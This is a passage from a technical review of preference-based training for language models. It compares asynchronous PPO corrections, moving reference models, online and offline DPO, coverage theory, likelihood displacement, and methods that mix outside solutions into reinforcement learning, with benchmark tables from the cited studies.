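Here the error is $+0.8$ for the right token and $-0.2$ for a wrong one, and the exact ratios are 4 and 0.25. The average correction is $0.2\times4\times0.8-0.8\times0.25\times0.2=0.6$, which raises the estimate from the stale 0.2 to the true value of 0.8. If the ratios were clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, repeated corrections would settle at 0.27, still close to the stale value. Few tokens change as much as this one, so clipping leaves a smaller error in practice.

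Each error gets only its own token's ratio rather than the product of all ratios since $t$, so the noise doesn't grow exponentially with length. The drawback is that even unclipped ratios don't give the right answer in general until the critic is accurate. Unequal weights also bring bootstrapping back into PPO, because the intermediate predictions no longer fully cancel as they do with equal weights, and the critic learns partly from its own output. COPC calculates these predictions before updating and keeps them fixed for the batch.

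In the policy update itself, COPC drops tokens whose ratios fall outside a chosen range. The comparison included V-trace, an older method from game-playing that also corrects returns, and AReaL, the strongest asynchronous rival. Average accuracies, in per cent, come from checked answers:

| Method | Mathematics with tools, Qwen3-4B | Questions answered by search, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
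| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| AReaL | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC without corrected advantages | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

Correcting the advantages therefore added 2.2 points on mathematics and 3.8 on search, where it also prevented a sharp late decline. On AIME 2025, final accuracy was about the same for every lag tested from 8 to 64 steps. A mathematics training step took 239 seconds, compared with 411 for synchronous PPO.

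Looser clipping in the advantage correction improved accuracy when the token filter was strict but reduced it when the filter was loose. The argument doesn't depend on rewards coming from a checker, so advantages should also go stale in RLHF with a critic, but these experiments didn't test a reward learned from preferences.

### Moving the reference model

In preference training, the closest analogue of a target network is a reference model that is updated toward the policy during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) apply this to DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* and call the result TR-DPO. A soft update mixes a share $\alpha$ of the policy's weights into the reference at every step, and a hard update replaces the reference with the policy every $\tau$ steps.

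The reason given for updating the reference model is that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and moves it to text that the dataset doesn't contain. As the gap between the two responses grows, the loss flattens and the shift becomes hard to reverse, but resetting the reference makes the loss steep again. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO raised the probability of sequences absent from the data, and both kinds of reference update lowered it.

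Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested IPO and KTO, a loss that rates responses singly rather than in pairs. The table gives win rates, in per cent and adjusted for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions with a GPT-4 model as judge. Both models had eight billion parameters:

| Loss | Llama-3 Base: fixed | Soft | Hard | Llama-3 Instruct: fixed | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
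| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The Base model was trained on other models' responses, and the Instruct model on its own. DPO and IPO gained more from a moving reference when trained on other models' responses, which might suggest that it helps most with off-policy data. However, KTO showed the opposite pattern, and the starting models also differed. Results with older Pythia models were less consistent. On dialogue and summarisation, TR-DPO won more often than it lost against DPO in 8 of 12 comparisons.

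A moving reference ties the policy less closely to the original model. At a given KL divergence from that model, the moving-reference versions scored as well as the ordinary ones or better, but they reached their best scores further away. The soft updates in the table used $\alpha=0.8$, so the reference trailed the policy by a fraction of a step. DPO's implied rewards then stay near zero, and every pair keeps about half its maximum weight in the gradient, however well the model has learned it. IPO loses its fixed stopping point, which was its main attraction. How far the policy moves then depends largely on how long training lasts.

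A slower average has a milder version of the same effect, as the equations in *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) show. Let $\tau$ now be the averaging rate, and let $c$ be the learning rate times $\beta$ times the curvature of the KL penalty. Under a steady gradient, the policy moves at a fraction $\tau/(\tau+c)$ of its unpenalised speed. If $\tau$ and $c$ are both 0.005, the policy keeps moving at half speed, whereas a fixed reference would stop it where the penalty balances the gradient. The lag between policy and average remains stable as long as $c<2-\tau$.

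As with OAPL's moving reference, this freedom is a risk mainly when the reward is learned. Using rewards based on checked answers, Zhang and Ba raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent, though they also changed the estimate of the KL penalty. The TR-DPO results can't show how serious the risk is for human preferences, because GPT-4 judged the outputs and had also rated the responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train the Base model.

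## Why fixed preference datasets fall behind fresh sampling

DPO and IPO train a policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons, whereas online RLHF uses the same comparisons to train a reward model that scores new responses. Online training therefore has no more information about human preferences than offline training, and in theory both have the same optimal policy, but online training usually gives better results. Experiments from 2024 linked much of this gap to how closely the training responses match what the model being trained would write. Those experiments used models that are small by today's standards, but tests from 2025 and 2026 found the same gap in models with eight billion parameters.

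### One loss, two sources of responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline runs that differ only in where the responses come from. Both minimise the IPO loss, which pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart until their log-ratio reaches a set target. The offline runs take their pairs from a dataset, while in the online runs the current policy writes both responses and a preference model chooses between them.

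An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model, trained on human comparisons, relabelled each dataset in place of human judges. The offline runs trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first used those pairs to train a smaller preference model. The policies and the smaller preference models each had 770 million parameters. The golden model then judged how often each policy's responses beat those of a strong fixed baseline.

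Online training takes more compute, so the researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model rather than equal compute. On all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena), the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell as training overfitted its imperfect objective. Online policies generally won more often at the same divergence, and their best win rates were higher on every dataset. The advantage was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

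The tuning favoured offline training, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths but used one group of settings for online training. The comparison doesn't show which method is better for a given compute budget.

### Five explanations and their tests

An online run generates new responses throughout training, so it might simply benefit from more varied data. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair of responses from an online run and trained a second policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs, the second policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online run.

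Access to a preference model can't explain the gap either, because the saved labels came from the one used in the online run. Shuffling changes only how well each pair matches the policy that learns from it. Some early updates use responses that the policy can't yet produce, and some late ones use responses that it no longer produces. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with asynchronous training tolerating short lags.

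Tang and colleagues also tested whether fixed datasets fall behind because their responses are too poor. They had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses improved the starting model only slightly. The usual theory predicts that offline training produces a better policy than the one that wrote the data, but here every trained policy was far worse. The researchers suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that the data source can produce every possible response.

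The third explanation is that offline policies may write worse responses because they are worse at telling good responses from bad ones. A policy trained with IPO can rank any two responses by their implied rewards. The separate preference models ranked about 70 to 90 per cent of pairs correctly on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at around 70 per cent. But among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies ranked the fixed pairs correctly slightly less than half the time and still wrote better responses than the offline policies.

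The two skills can diverge because an offline policy can learn to rank a pair correctly by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in all the runs, and it fell furthest in the offline ones. In online training, the pairs change as the policy changes, so the policy doesn't have to learn to rank a fixed set and keeps moving probability towards the better of its current responses.

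The contrastive loss is one possible cause of the gap. When Tang and colleagues replaced it with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, the gap remained on two of three datasets, while on Chatbot Arena offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run, so data variety explained more of the gap. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that, at lags of up to 63 updates, old data hurt DPO less than this kind of fine-tuning. Shuffling could move a pair by thousands of updates, so the best loss for old data may depend on how old the data are.

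The last explanation was that larger models would close the gap between online and ordinary offline training. The researchers trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and kept the preference model unchanged. The gap narrowed slowly, and they couldn't tell whether it would level off. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed much faster, so the order of the data may matter less for large models than it did at 770 million parameters.

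Changing the source of the responses did help. Tang and colleagues built pairs from the starting model and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 updates. Offline training worked best if at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or a source close to it, so the best fixed dataset resembles the first batch of an online run. Pairs that combined responses from updates 800 and 4,000 worked poorly despite the large difference in quality.

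### When fresh sampling matters most

Tajwar and colleagues found that the value of fresh sampling depends on how often the reference model already writes good responses. They began with a toy problem in which a response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward was known exactly. The best responses were rare under the reference model in one version of the problem and close to what it usually wrote in the other. In both versions, sampling small batches from recent policies worked better than sampling large batches less often, but old samples did much less harm when the best responses were close to the reference model's usual output.

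They then trained language models to write responses of a certain length. They could measure success exactly by length, while the online methods trained against a reward model learned from preference pairs. In the skewed version of the task, the researchers shortened 95 per cent of the responses in the preference data, so most of the data differed from what the reference model would write.

| Goal | Good responses under the reference model | Effect of fresh sampling | Effect of pushing down bad responses |
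|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest response | Rare | Better results | Better results |
| Shortest response, skewed data | Rare | Better results, with larger gaps in the learned reward | Better results |
| Average length | Common | Little difference | Little difference |

A fixed dataset contains few examples of a rare response, however long training lasts. If the reference model writes a response 0.1 per cent of the time and the dataset has one pair per prompt, the response appears in about one pair in 500. With fresh sampling, each update that makes the response more likely also makes it appear more often in later batches. The responses people prefer are probably often rare, since Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that annotators favour responses much longer than those typical in the data.

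The last column of the table compares methods that lower the probability of bad responses with methods that only raise the probability of good ones. On two preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, offline DPO improved the model more than fine-tuning on the preferred responses, according to reward models used in place of human judges. In the toy problem, a method that imitated the best of several samples did much better when the researchers added a term that lowered the probability of rejected responses.

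Combining fresh sampling with training that lowers the probability of bad responses also worked well. On the two tasks that rewarded short responses, online DPO learned faster and reached better final performance than offline DPO or PPO. Fresh sampling provides responses relevant to the current policy, and the contrast between good and bad ones gives a stronger signal from each batch. Tajwar and colleagues don't conclude that online DPO always beats PPO.

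They describe both techniques as "mode-seeking", meaning that training quickly concentrates probability on some of the good responses, whereas imitation spreads it over all the good responses in the data. In a policy with one logit per response, lowering one response's log-probability raises the logit of each other response in proportion to that other response's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. This speeds up learning if that alternative is good, but the dataset may contain no information about whether it is.

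### What the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical explanation based on coverage. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference data. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a number $C$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

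If any probability distribution counts as a policy, then for each response $y$ some policy always writes $y$, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. $C$ must therefore be at least the number of possible responses, which is about $10^{47}$ for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee good performance. Without that coverage, a policy can fit the preferences well on the reference model's responses and still score arbitrarily badly on the RLHF objective.

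#### A case with three responses

Take the earlier example in which the data contain only two of three possible responses. Call them $A$ and $B$, and let the missing response, $C$, be harmful. The reference model writes $A$ and $B$ equally often, $A$ has a reward one point higher than $B$, and $\beta=1$. These two policies have the same DPO loss:

| Policy | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Probability of $A$ divided by that of $B$ | Average DPO loss |
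|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 2.72 | 0.582 |
| Harmful | 0.0731 | 0.0269 | 0.9 | 2.72 | 0.582 |

The loss depends only on the ratio between $A$ and $B$, whose log is 1 in both rows. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose $A$ 73.1 per cent of the time, so the average loss is

$$-0.731\log\sigma(1)-0.269\log\sigma(-1)=0.582$$

More comparisons of $A$ with $B$ would not distinguish the safe policy from the harmful one, no matter how many were added. Because the two policies have equal losses, the loss does nothing to prevent training from producing the harmful one. Whether training produces it depends on the starting model and on how the network generalises.

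The KL penalty in online RLHF distinguishes the two policies. Suppose the reference model produces $C$ 1 per cent of the time and $A$ and $B$ 49.5 per cent each. The KL divergence from the reference model is then 0.12 for the safe policy and 3.83 for the harmful one. Nine in ten new responses from the harmful policy are $C$, and each of those has a penalty of $\log(0.9/0.01)=4.5$. If the reward model gives $A$ a score of 1 and $B$ a score of 0, online training favours the harmful policy only if the score for $C$ is above about 4.9. A reward model trained without examples of $C$ could score it that high, but only by making a large error.

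#### The weaker condition for online training

The general argument works the same way. Suppose that every score from the reward model lies between $-R$ and $R$. The best policy under that reward model must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. It can gain at most $2R$ in average score, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

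The reference model therefore needs to cover only the policies within this distance. For both methods, the bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to the coverage constant times the square root of the average squared reward error. The constant for online RLHF is never larger than the one for DPO and can be much smaller.

This explains why online training can do better, but not by how much. With scores of up to 5 and $\beta=0.05$, the limit on KL divergence is 200, which allows a policy to move very far. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even the weaker coverage constant can be exponentially large.

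#### Fresh responses without new labels

In the three-response case, the KL penalty identifies the harmful policy without any label for $C$. Song and colleagues turned this into a method called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and samples new responses from the current policy only to calculate the KL penalty. It doesn't need a reward model or new preference labels.

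When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 50.5 per cent with HyPO and 44.4 per cent with DPO. HyPO also lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4 per cent with HyPO and 42.2 per cent with DPO, though the standard deviation across three runs was about 2.5 points for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 30.7 per cent with HyPO and 28.4 per cent with DPO.

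HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better to new responses than a policy's implied rewards do.

#### Coverage that improves during training

The theory behind HyPO treats coverage as fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how coverage changes as the policy learns. With a large enough batch, an update brings the policy closer to the best one. The next batch then contains more of the responses that matter, which allows a more accurate update.

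For a simplified class of policies, they compare how many labelled pairs each approach needs to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, the requirements are

$$\text{offline: at least }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{on-policy: about }\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}+C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly the starting model can cover the best policy in the worst case, and $R$ limits the distance between the two. Offline, the term for poor coverage multiplies the term for precision, but with on-policy sampling the two roughly add. Poor coverage is still a serious problem in both cases, because even on-policy training has to begin with samples from the starting model.

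This result doesn't fully solve the original puzzle. Kim and colleagues assume that the on-policy learner gets new labels from the true preference source in every round, so it has information that the offline learner lacks. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model learned only from the same fixed pairs.

### When both responses lose probability

The three-response case shows that probability can move to a response outside the data without raising the DPO loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when DPO moves it there, and uses the term *likelihood displacement* for training in which the loss falls but the preferred responses become less likely. Typically the rejected responses lose even more probability, and other responses gain what both lost.

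In the simplest experiments, they trained each model on one prompt with two one-word answers. The table gives averages over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Preferred answer's probability at the start | At its largest drop | Answers with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
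| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | None among the main gainers |

In the last row, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". In the other rows, the two answers had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to a different or opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues explain this through how a language model chooses a token. The model multiplies its internal state by a vector for each token, and a larger product makes that token more likely. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, their shared meaning largely cancels, and what remains can point in an unexpected direction.

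For example, let the first number in each vector represent negation and the second emphasis. Let "No" be $(1,0)$, "Never" be $(1.5,1)$ and "Yes" be $(-1,0)$. The direction from "Never" to "No" is $(-0.5,-1)$. Its dot product with "Never" is $-1.75$, with "No" $-0.5$ and with "Yes" $+0.5$. Training therefore raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" because "Never" expresses stronger negation than "No".

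For longer responses, the researchers measure similarity with the internal states $h_k^+$ and $h_k^-$ that the model has just before each token of the preferred and rejected response:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^+,\;\sum_k h_k^-\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_k h_k^+\Big\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. Preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

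#### Refusals that turned into compliance

The same effect can damage safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, a judge model identified the refusals, and the researchers used DPO to train each chat model to prefer refusing. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

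Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of the refusal that a reward model had judged worse, relative to a very similar one it had judged better. Probability moved to harmful answers that were absent from those pairs, and refusal rates fell. When the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity (after adjusting for length), refusal rates rose. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

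The models generated the pairs that caused the damage, so those pairs were on-policy when training began. A set of responses from various other models, labeled by human raters, didn't cause displacement. Data from the starting model are therefore not automatically safe, and a pair also needs a clear difference between its two responses. The models generated the pairs only once in this experiment. Continued sampling might have limited the damage, because the harmful answers would have appeared in later batches and the judge would have marked them as worse than refusals.

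#### When displacement helps

The probability of both responses can also fall because the policy has generalised successfully. This happens in one of Song and colleagues' examples if its reward weights are reversed so that the unseen response is the best. Three responses have 0, 0.5 and 1 units of some quality, and each unit adds 9 points of reward. The starting model writes each response a third of the time, and the data compare only the first two. A policy that learns how much people value the quality will, at $\beta=1$, write the third response 98.9 per cent of the time. The probability of the preferred response in the data falls from 33 to 1.1 per cent because the policy has shifted probability to the better third response.

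This works only because the responses share a feature that the policy can learn about. In a simulation where every response had its own parameter, Song and colleagues found that DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even though it had no information about their quality. Language models do share features between responses, which may be why DPO often works well despite displacement. In the "No" and "Never" example, the shared features mislead the model.

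The dataset also affects how often displacement occurs. Tajwar and colleagues found that both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, but that the preferred responses became more likely when they trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. They attribute the difference to model size and to the clearer contrast between UltraFeedback responses, which came from models with different abilities.

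### Later tests on larger models

The comparison of copying intervals by Lanchantin and colleagues tested the gap on a larger model. Their offline run used the starting model's own responses, the kind of fixed data that worked best for Tang and colleagues. For chat, a reward model chose the best and worst responses to each prompt. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The results are in per cent:

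| Training | Updates between copies of the weights | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never copied | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 100 | – | 58.9 |
| DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 5 | 78.7 | – |
| DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 58.1 |

Offline training fell behind on both tasks. On mathematics, however, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after each one.

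The 30-point gap on chat may overstate how much fresh sampling usually helps. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, so the offline policy probably trained on the same responses many times. In some DPO runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generator, which can raise AlpacaEval scores even on a fixed dataset.

Kim and colleagues found a smaller gap with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from UltraFeedback and labels from a reward model. The starting model scored 32.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and offline DPO reached 41.3 per cent after three passes through its data. Online DPO, with new responses in each round, scored 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent after one, two and three rounds. On summaries written by a smaller Pythia model and judged by GPT-5 mini, offline DPO got worse after its first pass while online DPO kept improving.

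More rounds don't help every method. Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, which fits differences in reward and uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Its score peaked at 43.8 per cent after three rounds and fell to 42.9 per cent after five. As with OAPL's moving reference, each round applies the full reward again, so the policy concentrates on fewer and fewer responses. They also tested a version that subtracted a small, adjustable part of what the policy had already learned, and it reached 44.1 per cent after five rounds. Subtracting most of it would match theory more closely.

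Developers still use fixed datasets because fresh sampling needs a judge throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model writes a batch of responses before training starts or resumes, and developers can mix these with existing data. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to train agents for long research tasks, because running the agents during training is expensive. A fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and the developers pair its two best attempts with its two worst. When training begins, the attempts in the roughly 21,000 resulting pairs are close to what the model being trained would write, and those in each pair differ clearly in quality.

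Zhao and colleagues point out in their discussion of online preference training that fresh sampling is also limited. It can reveal mistakes in how the learner ranks its own responses, but it covers only responses the learner actually produces.

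## What responses from other models and people add

A model that trains only on its own responses can reinforce a good answer only after writing it. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a solution about once in 1,250 groups, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from the other groups. A stronger model or a person can provide a worked solution immediately. The same applies to chat, where responses from another source may contain facts or styles that the model would almost never produce. Replaying the model's past successes can't solve this problem, because the model must first produce some.

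### Mixing in a stronger model's solutions

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) adds outside solutions to GRPO. Its method, LUFFY, combines seven of the model's own attempts at a mathematics problem with one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. A checker scores all eight answers, and their mean score is the baseline, as in RLEP. The outside solution's advantage is $+0.875$ if all seven attempts fail but only $+0.125$ if six succeed, so imitation is strongest on problems the model can't yet solve.

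The outside tokens also need importance weights, but DeepSeek-R1 divides text into tokens differently from the learner, so computing its probabilities would take extra work. Yan and colleagues instead set the behaviour policy's probability to 1 for every token, which would work equally well for a human's solution. The weight is then the learner's own probability $\pi$ for the token. A token with probability 0.01 therefore has a hundredth of the influence of one with probability close to 1, so training mostly reinforces tokens that the model was already likely to produce. In a test of this version, accuracy rose quickly at first but ended about level with on-policy training, and the responses lost their variety.

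LUFFY therefore replaces $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, the function that ExGRPO later used for replayed responses. The table compares how strongly an outside token pulls on the model under three weightings, before multiplying by the advantage:

| Learner's probability for the token | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight $\pi$ | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
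| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Outside tokens influence training most when the model gives them a probability of 0.1. Those with a probability near zero still have only about a hundredth of the influence they would have in ordinary fine-tuning. LUFFY's convergence proof doesn't cover this set-up either, because it assumes that clipping keeps every weight above some positive minimum, and LUFFY doesn't clip the outside tokens. The bound in the proof becomes infinite as the smallest weight approaches zero.

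Yan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on about 45,000 problems. The model averaged 50.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with LUFFY, 45.5 with on-policy training, and 48.2 when fine-tuned on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning. On a set of hard problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model got almost no reward from on-policy training, but its reward rose steadily with LUFFY.

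#### A faulty baseline

The comparison with fine-tuning was wrong because of two bugs in widely used training software, which Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) reported in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. To save memory, the software splits each batch into parts and adds up their gradients, but with one common setting only the first part's gradient reached the optimiser. The other bug gave every part of a batch equal weight regardless of how many tokens it contained. Fixing both raised the fine-tuned model's average on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0 per cent. The gradient bug caused most of the drop in score, and it didn't affect LUFFY's training, which used different software. LUFFY's code did have the token-weighting bug, which Limozin and colleagues corrected before rerunning LUFFY.

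The corrected results, in per cent, come from checked answers on mathematics benchmarks (six for Qwen and five for Llama):

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on outside solutions | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then on-policy reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, as first reported | 50.1 | – |
| LUFFY, rerun by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3 | 14.4 |
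| Best of five mixing methods | 53.2 | 21.5 |

Even 50 steps of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning brought the Qwen model to 55.6 per cent, with a little over half of LUFFY's training compute. Limozin and colleagues explain that after fine-tuning, many of the model's own attempts succeed, whereas a mixed group combines one outside solution with seven attempts that mostly fail. LUFFY also gives very unlikely tokens small weights, which probably slows learning further, especially for the Llama model, which started with less mathematical skill.

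The correction strengthens the case for using outside solutions, since the best recipe begins by imitating them, but it undermines the claim that mixing them into the reinforcement learning works better. Mixing might still help a model that has already had proper fine-tuning, but none of the five methods' developers reported testing this, and Limozin and colleagues didn't test it.

Another approach gives the model the beginning of an outside solution and lets it write the rest. One such method, Prefix-RFT, scored 51.8 per cent on the Qwen benchmarks, again below fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the idea to hard problems, with openings very unlike the model's own text. It reproduces LUFFY as a baseline, and its tests of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for the constant in LUFFY's shaping function also led to 0.1.

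### Right answers and open-ended requests

For preference data, the benefit of outside responses may depend on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO, changing only the source of the responses. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback. The "on-policy" pairs came from the starting model, so they were on-policy only in the looser sense. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets.

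On AlpacaEval 2, the instruction-tuned Llama model did better with its own responses on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but better with outside responses on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). One possible reason is that open-ended requests have many good answers, and a group of different models produces more of them than one model does.

The pattern is only suggestive. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a category with 100 of them would have a standard error of four or five points. A language model judged the mathematics and coding answers by preference, so the results also don't show how many were correct.

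Mixing the two sources gave the best results. SimpleMix draws responses from both with equal probability and keeps the total number of pairs the same. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. HelpSteer2 is a second preference dataset:

| Data for DPO | Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | Llama Instruct, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
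| None | 8.5 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Outside | 14.2 | 27.9 | 14.7 | 24.8 |
| Own | 15.2 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 29.4 | 21.1 | 29.1 |

The mixture also beat HyPO, which uses the model's own responses only for the KL penalty, in all four settings.

Greater variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied responses from the Llama Instruct model by raising the sampling temperature or asking for a different answer, and the win rate fell. Those responses were also worse, with an average reward-model score of $-9.4$ at a temperature of 1, compared with $-3.4$ for the mixed data. The outside responses may therefore have helped because they were better. Keeping only the best 40 per cent of the outside pairs improved the mixture further.

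### Does the best source change during training?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ask when each source is useful. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO and tried all four orders of outside pairs (from UltraFeedback) and the model's own. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled every pair. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

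| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside | Outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses and Phi-2 from outside ones, although Phi-2's scores barely changed. The order mattered a great deal for Zephyr, which did best when trained on outside responses first and then on its own.

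Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In "preference injection", the model writes few good responses and needs varied examples to learn what people prefer. In "preference fine-tuning", it can already write good responses and gains more from high-quality data, usually its own.

#### Is the account circular?

The account describes the table, but the results can't contradict it because it defines the first stage as the one in which outside data help more. To test it, researchers would need a way to identify the stage without using the outcome.

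Sun and colleagues offer a score for identifying which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model compares two of the learner's responses with two outside ones, and the score is the share of comparisons that the learner's responses win. A score below 0.5 places the model in the first stage. Developers can calculate the score before a round of training.

After Sun and colleagues added two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the score correctly predicted the better source at 14 of 15 starting points. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its score of 0.58 predicted that its own data would work better, but outside data raised the win rate by 8.5 points and its own data raised it by 5.5. Their explanation is that Zephyr's responses were actually worse once length was taken into account. This may be true, but they offered it after seeing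 the result.

So the stage can be identified in advance, but the score provides little information about stages themselves. It compares the quality of two datasets using one preference model, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a different dataset or preference model could put the same learner in the other stage. The evidence that models pass through stages comes only from Zephyr, the one model that moved from one stage to the other. Llama-3 was in the second stage throughout, and Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia stayed in the first.

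Another Zephyr test is evidence against simply training on whichever source writes better responses. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses raised the win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's and 5.6 for Zephyr's own. Early in training, variety seems to matter as well as quality, and the score doesn't measure variety.

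### Source or quality?

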